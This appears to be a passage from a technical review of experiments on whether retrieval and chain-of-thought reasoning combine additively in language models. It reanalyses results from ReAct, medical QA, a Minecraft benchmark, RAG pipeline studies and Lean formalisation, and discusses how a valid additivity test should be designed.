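Singh and colleagues also built an index from text the models had already seen in training. For models with 728 million parameters or more, retrieving from this index gave 72–92% of the benefit of retrieving unseen text. Most of retrieval's benefit therefore came from helping the models recall their training data. Reasoning can also help with recall, so the gains from the two methods may overlap on well-documented facts.

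Zhao, Shao and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Fundamental Design Decisions of Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, measured how good a search has to be before retrieval improves a model's answers. They started with all the documents needed to answer a question and replaced a growing share with distractors, which are passages on the same topic that don't help answer it. They tested GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5-turbo and a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, all now obsolete. On HotpotQA's multi-hop questions, retrieval beat the unaided model once 20–40% of the needed documents were present. TriviaQA, which is mostly about famous people and events, required 80–100%, because the models could already answer many of the questions without retrieval.

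Documents helped less with writing Python code than with answering factual questions. Giving GPT-4o-mini all of the right documents instead of none raised its score from 27.3% to 78.7% on Natural Questions, but only from 43.3% to 49.0% on DS1000, a set of data-science programming problems. An encyclopedia passage often contains the answer, while library documentation describes a function that the model still has to use correctly. These models could also already use the popular libraries without documentation.

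The benefit of retrieval also depends on what the collection contains. *RAG over Thinking Traces Can Improve Reasoning Tasks* (2026) retrieved reasoning that other models had written while solving 59,000 problems. On reasoning-heavy tasks, this helped much more than retrieving general text, and full reasoning generally helped more than final answers alone. The poor results on GSM8K came from searching ordinary web text, so they don't apply to every collection.

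Given these results, accuracy should improve with CoT alone on GSM8K and mostly with retrieval on simple factual questions. A positive interaction is most likely when a task takes several steps and depends on facts the model lacks, as with multi-hop questions on obscure subjects or code for a private library. A negative interaction is more likely when the model has already stored the facts.

### Two early experiments with all four conditions

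*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) reports one of the first experiments with all four conditions. ReAct is a prompting method in which a model alternates between reasoning and searching. The model writes a thought about what it needs, then an action in a fixed format. Software carries out the action and adds the result, called an observation, to the text, and the model writes its next thought. On the earlier Hemingway question, the model might write that it needs the date of his debut novel, search for his page, read the date, and then write that it needs the date of the war novel.

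The model could take three actions. The first looked up a Wikipedia page by title and returned its first five sentences, or suggested similar titles if no such page existed. The second searched the page for a given phrase and returned the next sentence containing it. The third submitted the final answer. Yao and colleagues chose a search tool much weaker than the retrievers of the time so that the model would have to use reasoning to find the right page.

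Yao and colleagues tested the 540-billion-parameter PaLM on HotpotQA and on FEVER, where a model decides whether Wikipedia supports a claim, refutes it or does not settle it. Each prompt began with worked examples, six for HotpotQA and three for FEVER. They created the other conditions by deleting parts of these examples. Removing the actions and observations left CoT examples, removing the thoughts left examples that showed only searches, and removing all three left only questions and answers.

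In *Can large language models reason about medical questions?*, Liévin, Hother and colleagues (2022) ran a more conventional test, in which a single keyword search retrieved Wikipedia passages before the model answered. They gave InstructGPT, a GPT-3.5 model, multiple-choice questions from the US medical licensing exam (USMLE) and Indian medical entrance exams (MedMCQA). For CoT, they used five variants of "Let's think step by step", some with medical wording, and reported the average result.

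The interactions in the last column follow from the published scores.

| Test | Neither (%) | Retrieval only (%) | CoT only (%) | Both (%) | Interaction (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HotpotQA, PaLM | 28.7 | 25.7 | 29.4 | 27.4 | +1.0 |
| FEVER, PaLM | 57.1 | 58.9 | 56.3 | 60.9 | +2.8 |
| USMLE, InstructGPT | 46.0 | 47.3 | 46.1 | 46.4 | −1.0 |
| MedMCQA, InstructGPT | 44.0 | 46.7 | 40.4 | 42.5 | −0.6 |

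None of these interactions is clearly different from zero. Assuming independent errors, a test would need about 30,000 questions for the +1.0 interaction on HotpotQA to be two standard errors from zero, and about 5,000 claims for the +2.8 on FEVER. The USMLE test had about 1,300 questions, so the interaction's standard error is nearly three points.

The sign of the interaction is also a poor guide to whether to use the combination. On HotpotQA the interaction is positive, yet PaLM did worse with both techniques than with neither. Searching alone lowered its score by 3.0 points and CoT alone raised it by 0.7, so if the two effects simply added up, the combination would have lowered it by 2.3 points. The actual drop was 1.3. The combination was the best option on only one of the four tests, FEVER.

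To investigate the HotpotQA result, Yao and colleagues read 50 correct and 50 incorrect runs each from ReAct and CoT. Invented facts or steps caused 56% of CoT's failures and none of ReAct's. But reasoning errors caused 47% of ReAct's failures, compared with 16% of CoT's. In ReAct, these errors often involved the model repeating the same thought and action. Another 23% of ReAct's failures came from searches that returned nothing useful.

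Multiplying these shares by each method's failure rate gives rough estimates for all questions. Searching removed hallucinations that had caused wrong answers to about 40 in every 100 questions, but it added about 23 reasoning errors and 17 failed searches, which almost exactly cancelled the benefit. In the remaining failures, the answer was right but did not match the expected wording. The added reasoning errors are a form of interference, because searching made the reasoning worse.

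Some of that interference came from prompting models to do something they had not been trained to do. When only prompted, the 8- and 62-billion-parameter versions of PaLM did worse on HotpotQA with ReAct than with any of the other three methods. After Yao and colleagues fine-tuned them on 3,000 successful runs, ReAct became the best of the four, and the fine-tuned 62-billion-parameter model beat every prompting method on the 540-billion-parameter model. Developers now train models to use search tools, so the 2022 prompting scores are a poor guide to what current systems can do.

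Written thoughts helped more when a task involved a long series of actions. In ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, the best of six ReAct prompts succeeded in 71% of games, compared with 45% for the best prompt with actions alone. On a simulated shopping site, thoughts raised the success rate from 30.1% to 40.0%. Neither experiment can measure an interaction between thoughts and actions, because both tasks are impossible to complete without acting.

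In the medical tests, CoT lowered InstructGPT's MedMCQA score by 3.6 points without passages and by 4.2 points with them. It also lowered the score on PubMedQA, a reading comprehension test based on research abstracts, from 73.2% to 59.9%. A medical expert who read 50 of the model's explanations for USMLE questions found a faulty reasoning step in 29 of the 34 that led to a wrong answer. Twenty-two of the 34 also included some correct, relevant knowledge. Wikipedia passages could supply missing facts but could do little to correct faulty reasoning.

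GPT-4 reached 86.1% on the same licensing questions in 2023, so InstructGPT's weakness at medical reasoning is now mainly of historical interest. The experiment still illustrates the case of the "both needed" model in which CoT does not improve the reasoning.

### Choosing between memory and documents

Yao and colleagues got their best scores by letting the system switch between ReAct and self-consistency, a technique in which the model answers the same question many times with CoT and the most common answer is used. One hybrid started with ReAct and switched to self-consistency if ReAct had not answered within a set number of steps. The other started with self-consistency and switched to ReAct if no answer got at least half of the votes, a sign that the model's memory was unreliable on that question.

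| Method (PaLM, 2022) | HotpotQA (%) | FEVER (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One CoT answer | 29.4 | 56.3 |
| ReAct | 27.4 | 60.9 |
| Self-consistency, 21 answers | 33.4 | 60.4 |
| ReAct, then self-consistency | 35.1 | 62.0 |
| Self-consistency, then ReAct | 34.2 | 64.6 |

Self-consistency is the right baseline for the hybrids because both use repeated sampling. The better hybrid beat it by 1.7 points on HotpotQA and 4.2 on FEVER. With three to five samples, the hybrids matched the score self-consistency reached with 21.

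Liévin and colleagues found something similar by pooling votes. On the USMLE questions, a vote among six prompts without passages scored 50.0%, a vote among six with passages scored 49.3%, and a vote among all twelve scored 53.1%. Some of that gain may come from having more votes. On MedMCQA, the six prompts with passages scored highest, at 48.8%, compared with 47.6% for all twelve.

A model answering from memory and a model answering from retrieved documents get different questions wrong. A system can exploit this by choosing the source more likely to be right for each question, without combining the two in one answer. Such a system's "RAG plus CoT" score can therefore rise even when neither technique makes the other more effective within a single run.

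### Switching a reasoning model's thinking on and off

The PaLM and InstructGPT tests relied on prompts to produce reasoning. Some newer models have a built-in switch for it, usually called thinking mode, which allows a cleaner comparison. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested 13 such models with thinking on and off, with and without retrieval.

A language model wrote their 700 questions about the video game Minecraft, each with a short scenario and answerable from a March 2025 copy of the game's wiki. In one, a player has tamed and saddled a horse and then meets a skeleton horse, and the question is what the skeleton horse drops when killed. In the retrieval condition, the model being tested received five wiki passages, which included the passage the question was based on 91% of the time. Three other language models graded each answer as right (1 point), partly right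 (0.5) or wrong (0), and the scores below are averages.

The table omits the thirteenth model, Qwen3.5 122B-A10B, which also wrote the questions. The interactions again follow from the published scores.

| Model | Neither (%) | Retrieval only (%) | Thinking only (%) | Both (%) | Interaction (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 4B | 12.3 | 60.1 | 12.0 | 64.3 | +4.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 17.1 | 64.4 | 12.2 | 68.5 | +9.0 |
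| Qwen3 14B | 17.6 | 65.0 | 16.5 | 67.5 | +3.6 |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 16.3 | 64.3 | 18.4 | 69.3 | +2.9 |
| Qwen3 32B | 20.6 | 66.2 | 20.3 | 70.6 | +4.7 |
| Qwen3 235B-A22B | 24.1 | 68.4 | 23.3 | 71.9 | +4.3 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 26.4 | 64.8 | 27.7 | 72.4 | +6.3 |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 26.9 | 69.3 | 26.6 | 69.6 | +0.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 33.4 | 69.5 | 34.0 | 72.0 | +1.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.8 | 56.8 | 38.5 | 69.7 | −1.8 |
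| Qwen3.5 35B-A3B | 20.1 | 75.0 | 18.3 | 72.6 | −0.6 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 22.4 | 77.2 | 26.3 | 76.3 | −4.8 |

The interaction is positive for nine of the 12 models and averages about +2.6 points. Each score with retrieval has a margin of error of about two points, so an interaction of less than about four points could easily be noise for any one model. The consistency across models is more convincing than any single result. All six Qwen3 models have a positive interaction, and in five of them thinking slightly lowered the score without documents and raised it by 2.5 to 4.4 points with them. Changing the scale of the scores would not remove that reversal.

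The "both needed" model also predicts this result, since few language models contain much information about obscure game mechanics. Thinking can help a model pick the right fact out of the passages and apply it to the player's situation, but without the passages the model has few facts to use. Even so, most of the gain came from retrieval, which added 33 to 55 points by itself, while thinking on top of retrieval never added more than 13.

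Gemini 2.5 Flash, where thinking helped most, is a special case because thinking mainly led it to answer more questions. With retrieval on, thinking raised the share of answerable questions it attempted from 78.7% to 96.0%, but its accuracy on attempted questions barely changed, from 72.2% to 72.6%.

The token limit explains the losses for the two Qwen3.5 models. An answer scored zero if the model used up its 16,000-token budget before finishing. The published rates imply that, with thinking and retrieval both on, this happened on roughly 3% of the answerable questions for the 27B model and 6% for the 35B. On the questions they finished and attempted, both models were slightly more accurate with thinking than without, so a larger budget might have removed the apparent harm.

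Thakur and colleagues also wrote 300 questions about items that appeared in the game's wiki only after the March 2025 copy. The correct response is to state that the information is missing. The two techniques interacted much more strongly on these questions, positively for one model and negatively for another. Without thinking, Qwen3 30B-A3B responded correctly to 49.0% of them with no documents and 44.7% with documents. With thinking, the figures were 11.4% and 60.5%, an interaction of +53 points. For Gemma 4 31B, retrieval alone raised the rate from 6.0% to 83.3%, but retrieval with thinking reached only 65.0%, an interaction of −19 points, although the same model had a small positive interaction on accuracy.

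Many of the lost admissions became flat denials. When asked about copper horse armor, a later addition, Qwen3 32B replied that no such item existed, so it would give zero armor points. Thakur and colleagues count such denials as failures because the model has no information about what the developers added after its information ends. Their results on thinking change if denials count as admissions, so these interactions depend heavily on the scoring rule.

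### Adding reasoning when the documents are already there

Many experiments keep retrieval on and vary only the prompt. They can show whether CoT is worth adding to a RAG system, but not whether it would help more without retrieved documents. Zhao and colleagues compared nine prompts this way on three sets of factual questions and three sets of Python problems. They concluded that prompting methods help substantially with code but very little with factual questions.

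A fair test of CoT has to separate the effect of the written steps from that of the worked examples that often come with them. One of the nine prompts had examples without reasoning and another had examples with it, so comparing their scores isolates the effect of the steps. Comparing a plain instruction with and without a cue to think step by step does the same. This table shows the change in score, in percentage points, from adding only the steps.

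| Model and prompt | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | CoNaLa (code) | DS1000 (code) | PNE (code) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 13B, no examples | −1.7 | −1.5 | −1.7 | +2.4 | −5.8 | −12.6 |
| Llama 2 13B, examples | +0.7 | −0.4 | +1.9 | +6.0 | −4.4 | −12.6 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, no examples | −1.2 | −0.6 | −0.7 | +1.2 | +1.9 | −3.0 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, examples | +1.8 | +2.2 | +2.8 | −3.6 | −2.5 | −5.3 |
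| GPT-4o-mini, no examples | +0.9 | 0.0 | −0.7 | +3.5 | −7.0 | −3.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini, examples | −1.7 | −2.3 | +1.5 | −3.6 | −4.4 | +3.5 |

(For the code problems, Zhao and colleagues replaced Llama 2 with CodeLlama, a version trained further on Python.)

Seen this way, the benefit for code mostly disappears. Reasoning steps helped in only six of the 18 code comparisons. The most striking result in the original tables is on CoNaLa, a set of mostly one-line problems, where CodeLlama rose from 21.4% with a plain instruction to 41.7% with CoT examples. But examples without reasoning brought it to 35.7%, so about 14 of the 20 points came from seeing solved problems. The set has at most 100 problems, so the remaining six points represent at most six problems.

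HotpotQA was the only question set where adding reasoning steps to the prompt's examples helped all three models, by 1.5 to 2.8 points. When Zhao and colleagues repeated the test on GPT-4o-mini with two other retrievers, the steps added 3.9 and 5.7 points. These gains fit the idea that multi-hop questions such as HotpotQA's require more reasoning after retrieval. With the original retriever, however, GPT-4o-mini scored higher with a plain instruction and no examples (49.4%) than with CoT examples (46.3%), so switching to the full CoT prompt would have lowered its score.

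A small net change in score can also combine many gains and losses on individual questions. Switching GPT-3.5-turbo from the plain instruction to CoT examples raised its HotpotQA score by 1.1 points: the model newly solved 8.7% of the questions and newly failed 7.6%. In one DS1000 failure, a model had written correct code with the plain prompt, but its CoT reasoning led it to add an unrequested clustering step.

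Retrieval also changes which questions a model gets right. Even when Zhao and colleagues supplied all the correct documents, the models got 2.4–6.9% of factual questions wrong that they had answered correctly without them. In one case, the document gave two dates for an Indian research institute, and the model answered with the year the institute gained university status instead of the year it took its name.

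### Adding evidence when the model is already reasoning

Advani (2026), in *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons*, did the reverse, keeping CoT on and adding evidence. Advani collected 10,734 examples of step-by-step reasoning from three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using questions from HotpotQA, GSM8K and ARC (school science). The RAG condition had no retriever. Instead, the experimenter gave the models the correct supporting text, known as oracle evidence.

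Advani measured the quality of the reasoning as well as the answers. Other language models scored each step as correct (1), partly flawed (0.5) or wrong (0), and each chain's score was the average over its steps. Depending on the model, 50–69% of the correct final answers came from chains that scored below 0.8. Measuring accuracy alone can therefore miss much of how evidence improves or harms the reasoning.

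Evidence improved the steps most on HotpotQA, with effect sizes (Cohen's *d*) of 0.51 to 0.93, compared with 0.23 to 0.43 on GSM8K and about zero on ARC. Cohen's *d* is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one.

For GSM8K and ARC, the "context" Advani supplied was the correct breakdown of the problem into steps, not a set of retrieved documents. A model given the solution method will naturally write better steps. This is closer to retrieving other models' reasoning than to searching an encyclopedia, so the GSM8K result is not evidence that ordinary RAG improves arithmetic and does not contradict the finding that retrieval doesn't help with it.

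The scoring may also have favored the evidence condition. According to the paper's supplement, the judge received the context and checked whether it supported each step. A model given the same context could therefore raise its score just by staying close to the wording, in which case the HotpotQA effect would partly measure faithfulness to the supplied sentences.

The mix of errors also changed when the models had evidence. Calculation errors, which here include misapplied facts, fell from 60.3% to 52.7% of all errors, while hallucinations rose from 25.2% to 29.7% and invalid inferences from 14.3% to 17.6%. These are shares of the total number of errors, which may have shrunk. If evidence reduced that total by more than about 15%, the models hallucinated less often with evidence than without it.

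## Why gains measured separately often fail to add up

Few experiments test RAG and CoT in all four conditions (neither, each alone, and both), so engineers often estimate the joint gain by adding up gains from separate studies. People who build retrieval systems also add up separately measured gains, and in 2026 one group tested how well this works.

### How retrieval components combine

In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, Levy, Shlomov and Choshen (2026) used a test framework called LASAGNA to vary eight parts of a RAG pipeline, including the embedding model, how documents are split into passages, whether and how the question is rewritten before the search, and "agentic gates", which are extra model calls that check the evidence or the draft answer. Testing every combination would have taken 30,720 configurations. They ran 167 that together show how pairs of parts interact,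 and another 138 in narrower experiments. The results test whether gains measured one at a time add up, but they don't measure the interaction between RAG and CoT because CoT was not one of the eight parts.

The researchers measured search quality with NDCG@10, a score from 0 to 1 that is high when relevant documents come near the top of the first ten results. The basic pipeline scored 0.412. The table shows the three changes that helped most when added to it separately, and how much the score fell when each was removed from a finished pipeline that had all three.

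| Change | Gain when added alone | Loss when removed from the finished pipeline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A second model reorders the results (reranking) | 0.084 | 0.072 |
| Each passage carries the first 100 tokens of its document | 0.062 | 0.055 |
| A filter that favors varied results is off | 0.046 | 0.029 |
| Sum | 0.192 | 0.156 |

The separate gains add up to 46.6% of the starting score, but the finished pipeline improved on that score by only 0.071, or 17.2%. Across 17 combinations, the pipelines fell short of the predicted gain by 7% to 72%, with a median shortfall of 41%.

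The shortfall can't come entirely from overlap between techniques, which Levy and colleagues give as its main cause. An example of overlap is that reranking already pushes weak passages down the list, which leaves less for switching off the variety filter to fix. When techniques only duplicate each other, the losses from removing each one must add up to less than their joint gain. In the "either suffices" model, for instance, the two techniques together gain 60 points, and removing either one lowers the score by 20 points. In the pipeline, the three losses add up to more than twice the total improvement. The finished pipeline also contained several other changes, and one of them, a different ordering of the passages, lowered the score when added alone, so some of the shortfall probably comes from these changes.

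Interactions between individual pairs of components were hard to estimate. Levy and colleagues ran six two-by-two tests on 76 questions. The largest interaction, between reranking and the weight given to keyword search, was −0.110, with a 95% confidence interval that excluded zero. On 96 new questions, the same interaction was +0.027. The interaction between reranking and the variety filter was −0.058 on both sets of questions.

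Gains in faithfulness seemed to add up much better. Based on four separate improvements, the expected increase was 28%, and the best complete pipeline reached 32%. But Levy and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that this is not a controlled test, because the best pipeline did not contain exactly those four components. It was also the best of 113, so its score was probably partly luck. One component, a gate that drafts several answers and verifies them, supplied about two-thirds of the expected gain, which left little room for overlap with the other three.

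The researchers had also decided in advance to count additivity as refuted if interactions between pairs of parts explained at least 20% of the variation in faithfulness. The interactions explained less than that. In an early analysis, the interaction between the question-rewriting method and the type of gate had explained about 20% by itself. A follow-up on 43 questions confirmed this interaction (p = 0.007) but found that it explained only about 3%.

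That pair is the closest thing to CoT in LASAGNA, since splitting a question into sub-questions and checking a draft both involve written reasoning. In the follow-up, splitting the question scored 5.0 points below the additive forecast without a gate to check the answer, and 4.7 points above it with the draft-and-verify gate. With so few questions, these differences are only suggestive.

In another experiment, Levy and colleagues kept the passages each pipeline had retrieved but replaced the model that writes the answer, GPT-5.1, with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The faithfulness of the lightest pipeline rose from 0.565 to 0.749, while three heavier ones gained between 0.027 and 0.083. The lightest pipeline's greater room to improve doesn't explain the difference, because its share of unsupported claims also fell the most in relative terms, by 42% compared with 11–31% for the others. A better model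 and a better pipeline can therefore partly replace each other. If CoT works like a better model, it should add less to a well-built RAG system than to a crude one. Every pipeline in the experiment had documents, so the results don't show whether CoT helps more with documents than without.

Some engineers search over whole pipelines instead of adding up separately measured gains. *RAGSmith* (Kartal, Kose and colleagues, 2025) searched 46,080 possible pipelines using a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines the best candidates. It tried about 100 pipelines for each of six subjects. The winners beat a basic RAG system by 3.8% on average, a modest gain from tuning everything together.

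### A claim that weak components reinforce each other

*Beyond Component Strength* (Krishnan, 2025) reports a combined gain larger than the sum of the separate gains. Krishnan started with a RAG system that had 57 documents and added a web search for questions the documents covered poorly, a pair of models to check each answer, and a confidence threshold that varied with the question's difficulty. According to the paper, none of these helped alone, but together they cut the share of questions the system declined to answer from 40% to 2%.

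| Configuration | Questions | Declined to answer (%) | Recorded as hallucination (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basic system | 25 | 40 | 0 |
| Web search only | 25 | 40 | 0 |
| Two checkers only | 25 | 0 | 40 |
| Adaptive threshold only | 25 | 40 | 0 |
| All three | 50 | 2 | 40 |

The published results do not support the claim. With only the two checkers, the system abstained on 0% of questions, compared with 2% with all three additions. Krishnan explains that the 0% was a labeling artifact. The system still replied that it did not have enough information, but the checkers labeled that reply "unsupported" instead of "abstained", and the scoring counted it as a hallucination. The full system has the same 40% hallucination rate, so the same relabeling may explain its low abstention rate. It also reportedly refused 34% of adversarial queries, which made up half of its questions. Those refusals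 alone would amount to 17% of all questions, so most of them must have had another label if the overall abstention rate was 2%.

The comparison was also uneven, because the full system had extra modules and faced 25 attempts to manipulate it in addition to the 25 harmless questions given to the other versions. Krishnan did not test any two components together, so even a real improvement would not have shown which ones reinforced each other. The study is therefore not good evidence of super-additive gains.

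### When the direct answer contains reasoning

A two-by-two test of RAG and CoT assumes that the model does not reason in the two conditions without CoT. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, found that this assumption often fails. They compared CoT with two kinds of direct answer in 29 open-weight models. For a requested answer, the prompt asked for only the final answer. For a forced answer, the software wrote the opening of the answer into the model's reply and stopped the model after at most 16 more tokens, which left no room to reason. Of the 20 published comparisons they reviewed, only four constrained the direct answer.

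Even when the prompt requested only an answer, the models wrote more than 16 tokens 43% of the time on GSM8K and on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. About two-thirds of these long answers contained a reasoning step. On MATH-500, long answers were correct 38.0% of the time. On the same questions, forced answers were correct 17.7% of the time and CoT answers 46.9%, so reasoning that the prompt hadn't requested provided much of CoT's benefit.

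The measured gain from CoT can depend heavily on whether the baseline uses requested or forced answers. Ariel and colleagues ran Qwen4-Max, a commercial model from Alibaba, on MATH-500 with its reasoning mode off. CoT gained 2.7 points over requested answers and 16.0 points over forced ones. A simple formula accounts for most of the difference. If long requested answers score like CoT and short ones score like forced answers, the gain over requested answers is $(1 - w)$ times the gain over forced answers, where $w$ is the share of requested answers that are long. For Qwen4-Max, that share was 79%, so the formula gives 0.21 × 16.0, or about 3.4 points, compared with the measured 2.7.

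The wording of the prompt also affects how often the model gives a long answer. On GSM8K, every answer was long when the prompt did not mention showing working, and a third were still long when the prompt forbade it "under any circumstances". Accuracy on forced answers stayed between 22.8% and 25.1% across all the wordings.

Switching off a reasoning mode does not solve the problem, since the model can still reason in its visible reply. The thinking-off scores in the Minecraft tests by Thakur and colleagues may partly reflect such reasoning. Ariel and colleagues note that users can no longer switch reasoning off in the current flagship models of three leading developers.

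### How unasked reasoning distorts the interaction

Suppose the true gain from CoT, measured against forced answers, is $G_0$ without documents and $G_1$ with them, so the true interaction is $G_1 - G_0$. Let $w_0$ and $w_1$ be the shares of requested answers in which the model reasons unasked. If unasked reasoning works as well as CoT, an experiment with requested answers will find an interaction of

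$$I_{\text{measured}} = (1-w_1)\,G_1 - (1-w_0)\,G_0$$

A model may reason step by step without being asked. If retrieved documents do not affect how often it does this, the measured interaction between retrieval and CoT has the right sign but is too small. But if the documents change how often it does this, the experiment can find an interaction where there is none. This could happen even if retrieval and CoT each added exactly 20 points, with or without the other.

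| How often the model reasons unasked | Neither (%) | Retrieval only (%) | CoT only (%) | Both (%) | Measured interaction (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never (forced answers) | 30 | 50 | 50 | 70 | 0 |
| 50% without documents, 10% with | 40 | 52 | 50 | 70 | +8 |
| 10% without documents, 50% with | 32 | 60 | 50 | 70 | −8 |

The apparent gain from retrieval alone also changes, from 20 points to 12 in the second row and 28 in the third. A real interaction can even change sign. In the "both needed" example, the interaction was +16 points. If the model reasoned unasked half the time with documents and never without them, the retrieval-only score would rise from 36% to 54% and the interaction would fall to −2 points.

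Ariel and colleagues did not compare prompts with and without documents, so the direction of the effect is unknown. They did show that other text in the prompt can have a large effect. When they put five example questions with bare answers before the real question, the share of long answers on GSM8K fell from 43.7% to 4.0%. The examples seemed to lower accuracy by 5.7 points with requested answers, but raised it by 2.9 points with forced answers. Retrieved passages don't demonstrate how to give a bare answer, so they may change the model's behavior less. Models also reasoned unasked more often on harder questions, so a document that makes a question easier could reduce unasked reasoning.

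One of the benchmarks, HotpotQA, did supply each question with ten Wikipedia passages, most of them distractors. The median gain from CoT was 0.7 points over forced answers and 1.6 over requested ones. These figures measure what CoT adds when the model already has the evidence, or $S_{RC} - S_R$ in the earlier notation. They are about as small as the gains Zhao and colleagues found on HotpotQA with retrieved documents. They aren't enough to calculate the interaction, because there was no version without the passages.

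Forced answers are also an imperfect baseline. On HotpotQA, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash scored 62.6% when the prompt requested an answer, 55.0% with forced answers and 63.4% with CoT, so its gain from CoT is 0.8 or 8.4 points, depending on the baseline. Unrequested reasoning explains little of the 7.6-point difference between the baselines, because requested answers longer than 16 tokens account for only one point of it. Starting the model's reply for it, or cutting the reply short, probably made its answers worse, so the smaller gain is more believable here.

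### When documents and reasoning share a token budget

Retrieved text and written reasoning both use tokens, but developers usually charge less for tokens a model reads than for those it writes. With GPT-5.4 mini, the prices are $0.75 and $4.50 per million tokens, so one token of reasoning costs as much as six tokens of retrieved text. Ten 100-word passages, at roughly 130 tokens each, cost about as much as 220 tokens of reasoning. If a system calls the model several times, the passages add to the bill each time they are included.

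In *Thinking Costs Tokens*, Nolasque, Grey and colleagues (2026) used these prices to set budgets for 1,000 questions about financial reports, all requiring multi-step arithmetic. They compared two systems based on GPT-5.4 mini. One retrieved evidence and answered in a single call. The other planned its searches, wrote one or more candidate answers, checked their arithmetic and sources, and tried to fix errors if it had enough tokens left. Both systems used retrieval, so the experiment measures the value of planning and checking, not of CoT itself.

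| Budget (in output tokens or their equivalent) | Single call (%) | Planning and checking (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 18.0 | 0.1 |
| 1,500 | 20.6 | 24.0 |
| 42,000 | about 40 | about 44 |

With a budget of 1,000 tokens, the second system's planning call left too few tokens to write an answer. At every budget large enough for both a plan and an answer, this system led by three to five points. Most of the improvement at larger budgets came from sources other than planning and checking. The single-call system could never write more than 256 tokens, yet its accuracy more than doubled as the limit on retrieved items rose from two to 18. For these questions, more evidence helped far more than planning and checking did, although the cap on answer length meant that the experiment didn't test long reasoning.

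A fixed budget can make gains sub-additive even when documents and reasoning do not otherwise affect each other. Suppose the budget left after the question and instructions can pay for either 3,600 tokens of retrieved text or 600 tokens of CoT reasoning. Splitting it evenly would give the combination only 1,800 tokens of text and 300 of reasoning. A company with a fixed cost per question needs to know how well that split works, but a researcher testing whether the techniques interact should give the combination the full 3,600 tokens of text and 600 of reasoning.

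### What a valid test of additivity would need

A valid test needs all four conditions, with the same model and questions in each. Each extra component doubles the number of conditions, so Krishnan's three components would have required eight. Where the model allows it, the experimenter should collect both requested and forced answers, with and without documents, and report how often the requested ones are long. Repeating the no-retrieval conditions with irrelevant passages about as long as the retrieved documents would also help. If the irrelevant passages change how often the model reasons without being asked, part of the apparent effect of retrieval comes from the longer prompt.

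The scoring has to treat all four conditions alike. Ariel and colleagues asked models to put their answers in a marked box, but one large Qwen model usually left out the box when it answered directly. Strict scoring counted those answers as wrong, so CoT appeared to gain 85.4 points on GSM8K over asking for a direct answer. When the scoring also accepted correct answers outside the box, the gain was 56.8 points. For the same reason, scorers need to label refusals consistently and count replies that hit the token limit separately.

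The test would also need about 2,500 questions for a four-point interaction to be two standard errors from zero, assuming scores near 50% and independent errors. Testing several prompt wordings would show whether the result depends on one phrase, and repeating the test on a second set of questions would guard against reversals like the one in LASAGNA.

Even a precise result may hold only for the collection tested. Levy and colleagues compared the same pipelines on document collections of different sizes. One pipeline was slightly behind another at 5,000 and 15,000 documents, moved ahead at 25,000, and led by 13.7% at 200,000. An interaction measured on a small test collection could change in the same way, so the experimenter should repeat the four conditions at the collection size the real system will use.

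## Tasks where every element must come from a fixed list

In some tasks, every element of a valid output must come from a fixed inventory, which is a closed list or collection. For example, a medical bill can carry only codes from the current code book, and a program can call only functions that its libraries contain. An output can fail by naming an item that does not exist, which software can detect by checking the list, or by choosing or combining real items wrongly, which is much harder to detect. Retrieval mainly prevents the first failure and reasoning the second, so these tasks should resemble the "both needed" model.

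Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) give an example of each failure in *ARIA*. They had several models translate Köthe's conjecture, a statement about three kinds of ideal in algebra, into Lean, a language in which software can check mathematics. Every term had to come from Lean's main library, Mathlib, or be defined using Mathlib's terms. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro used the term IsNil, which is not in Mathlib, so its translation did not compile. Goedel-V2, a model trained for this kind of translation, used only real terms, and its version compiled. But it used the same term for all three kinds of ideal, so its translation did not state the conjecture.

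### Building mathematical statements from a library

Wang and colleagues' system, Aria, translates statements into Lean without proving them. A language model lists the concepts that a statement depends on, and a search engine finds the closest Mathlib entries for each one. The model must then choose a name from the results or report that nothing matches. For one test conjecture, the model found an entry for "regular sequence" but none for "system of parameters". When a concept is missing, the model breaks it into simpler concepts and searches for those, until every branch of the resulting concept graph ends in something Mathlib contains.

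Aria then builds the missing definitions from the bottom of the graph up. For each one, the model receives the finished code for the simpler concepts and writes a definition, which Lean's compiler checks. If the code fails, the model gets the error message and tries again, up to 16 times. It writes the final statement in the same way.

Wang and colleagues removed the search, the planning and the correction loop one at a time. They tested on 14 conjectures from commutative algebra and on FATE-X, a set of 100 algebra problems from PhD exams and research papers.

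| Version | Conjectures translated correctly (of 14) | FATE-X: compiled (%) | FATE-X: compiled and judged correct (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full Aria | 6 | 69 | 44 |
| No library search | 0 | 61 | 43 |
| No planning | 1 | 69 | 38 |
| No correction | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, one attempt | 0 | 27 | 21 |

Without the library search, success on the conjectures fell from 42.9% to zero, but final accuracy on FATE-X fell only from 44% to 43%, a difference of one problem. In their discussion, Wang and colleagues say that final accuracy on FATE-X fell from 69% to 61%, but those figures are compilation rates.

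A difference of one problem is well within the error of the automatic judge that decides whether a compiled statement has the intended meaning. Two mathematicians checked the 69 statements that the full system compiled on FATE-X and found 52 correct. The judge accepted 44, including two wrong ones, and rejected ten correct ones.

The correction loop probably explains why retrieval mattered so little on FATE-X. If the model guesses a name that Mathlib lacks, the compiler reports an unknown identifier, and the model can keep guessing until it finds the right one. On the conjectures, Wang and colleagues report that the model without search invented definitions and treated them as if Mathlib contained them. It therefore had no reason to build them. On these problems, retrieval also showed the model which definitions Mathlib lacked.

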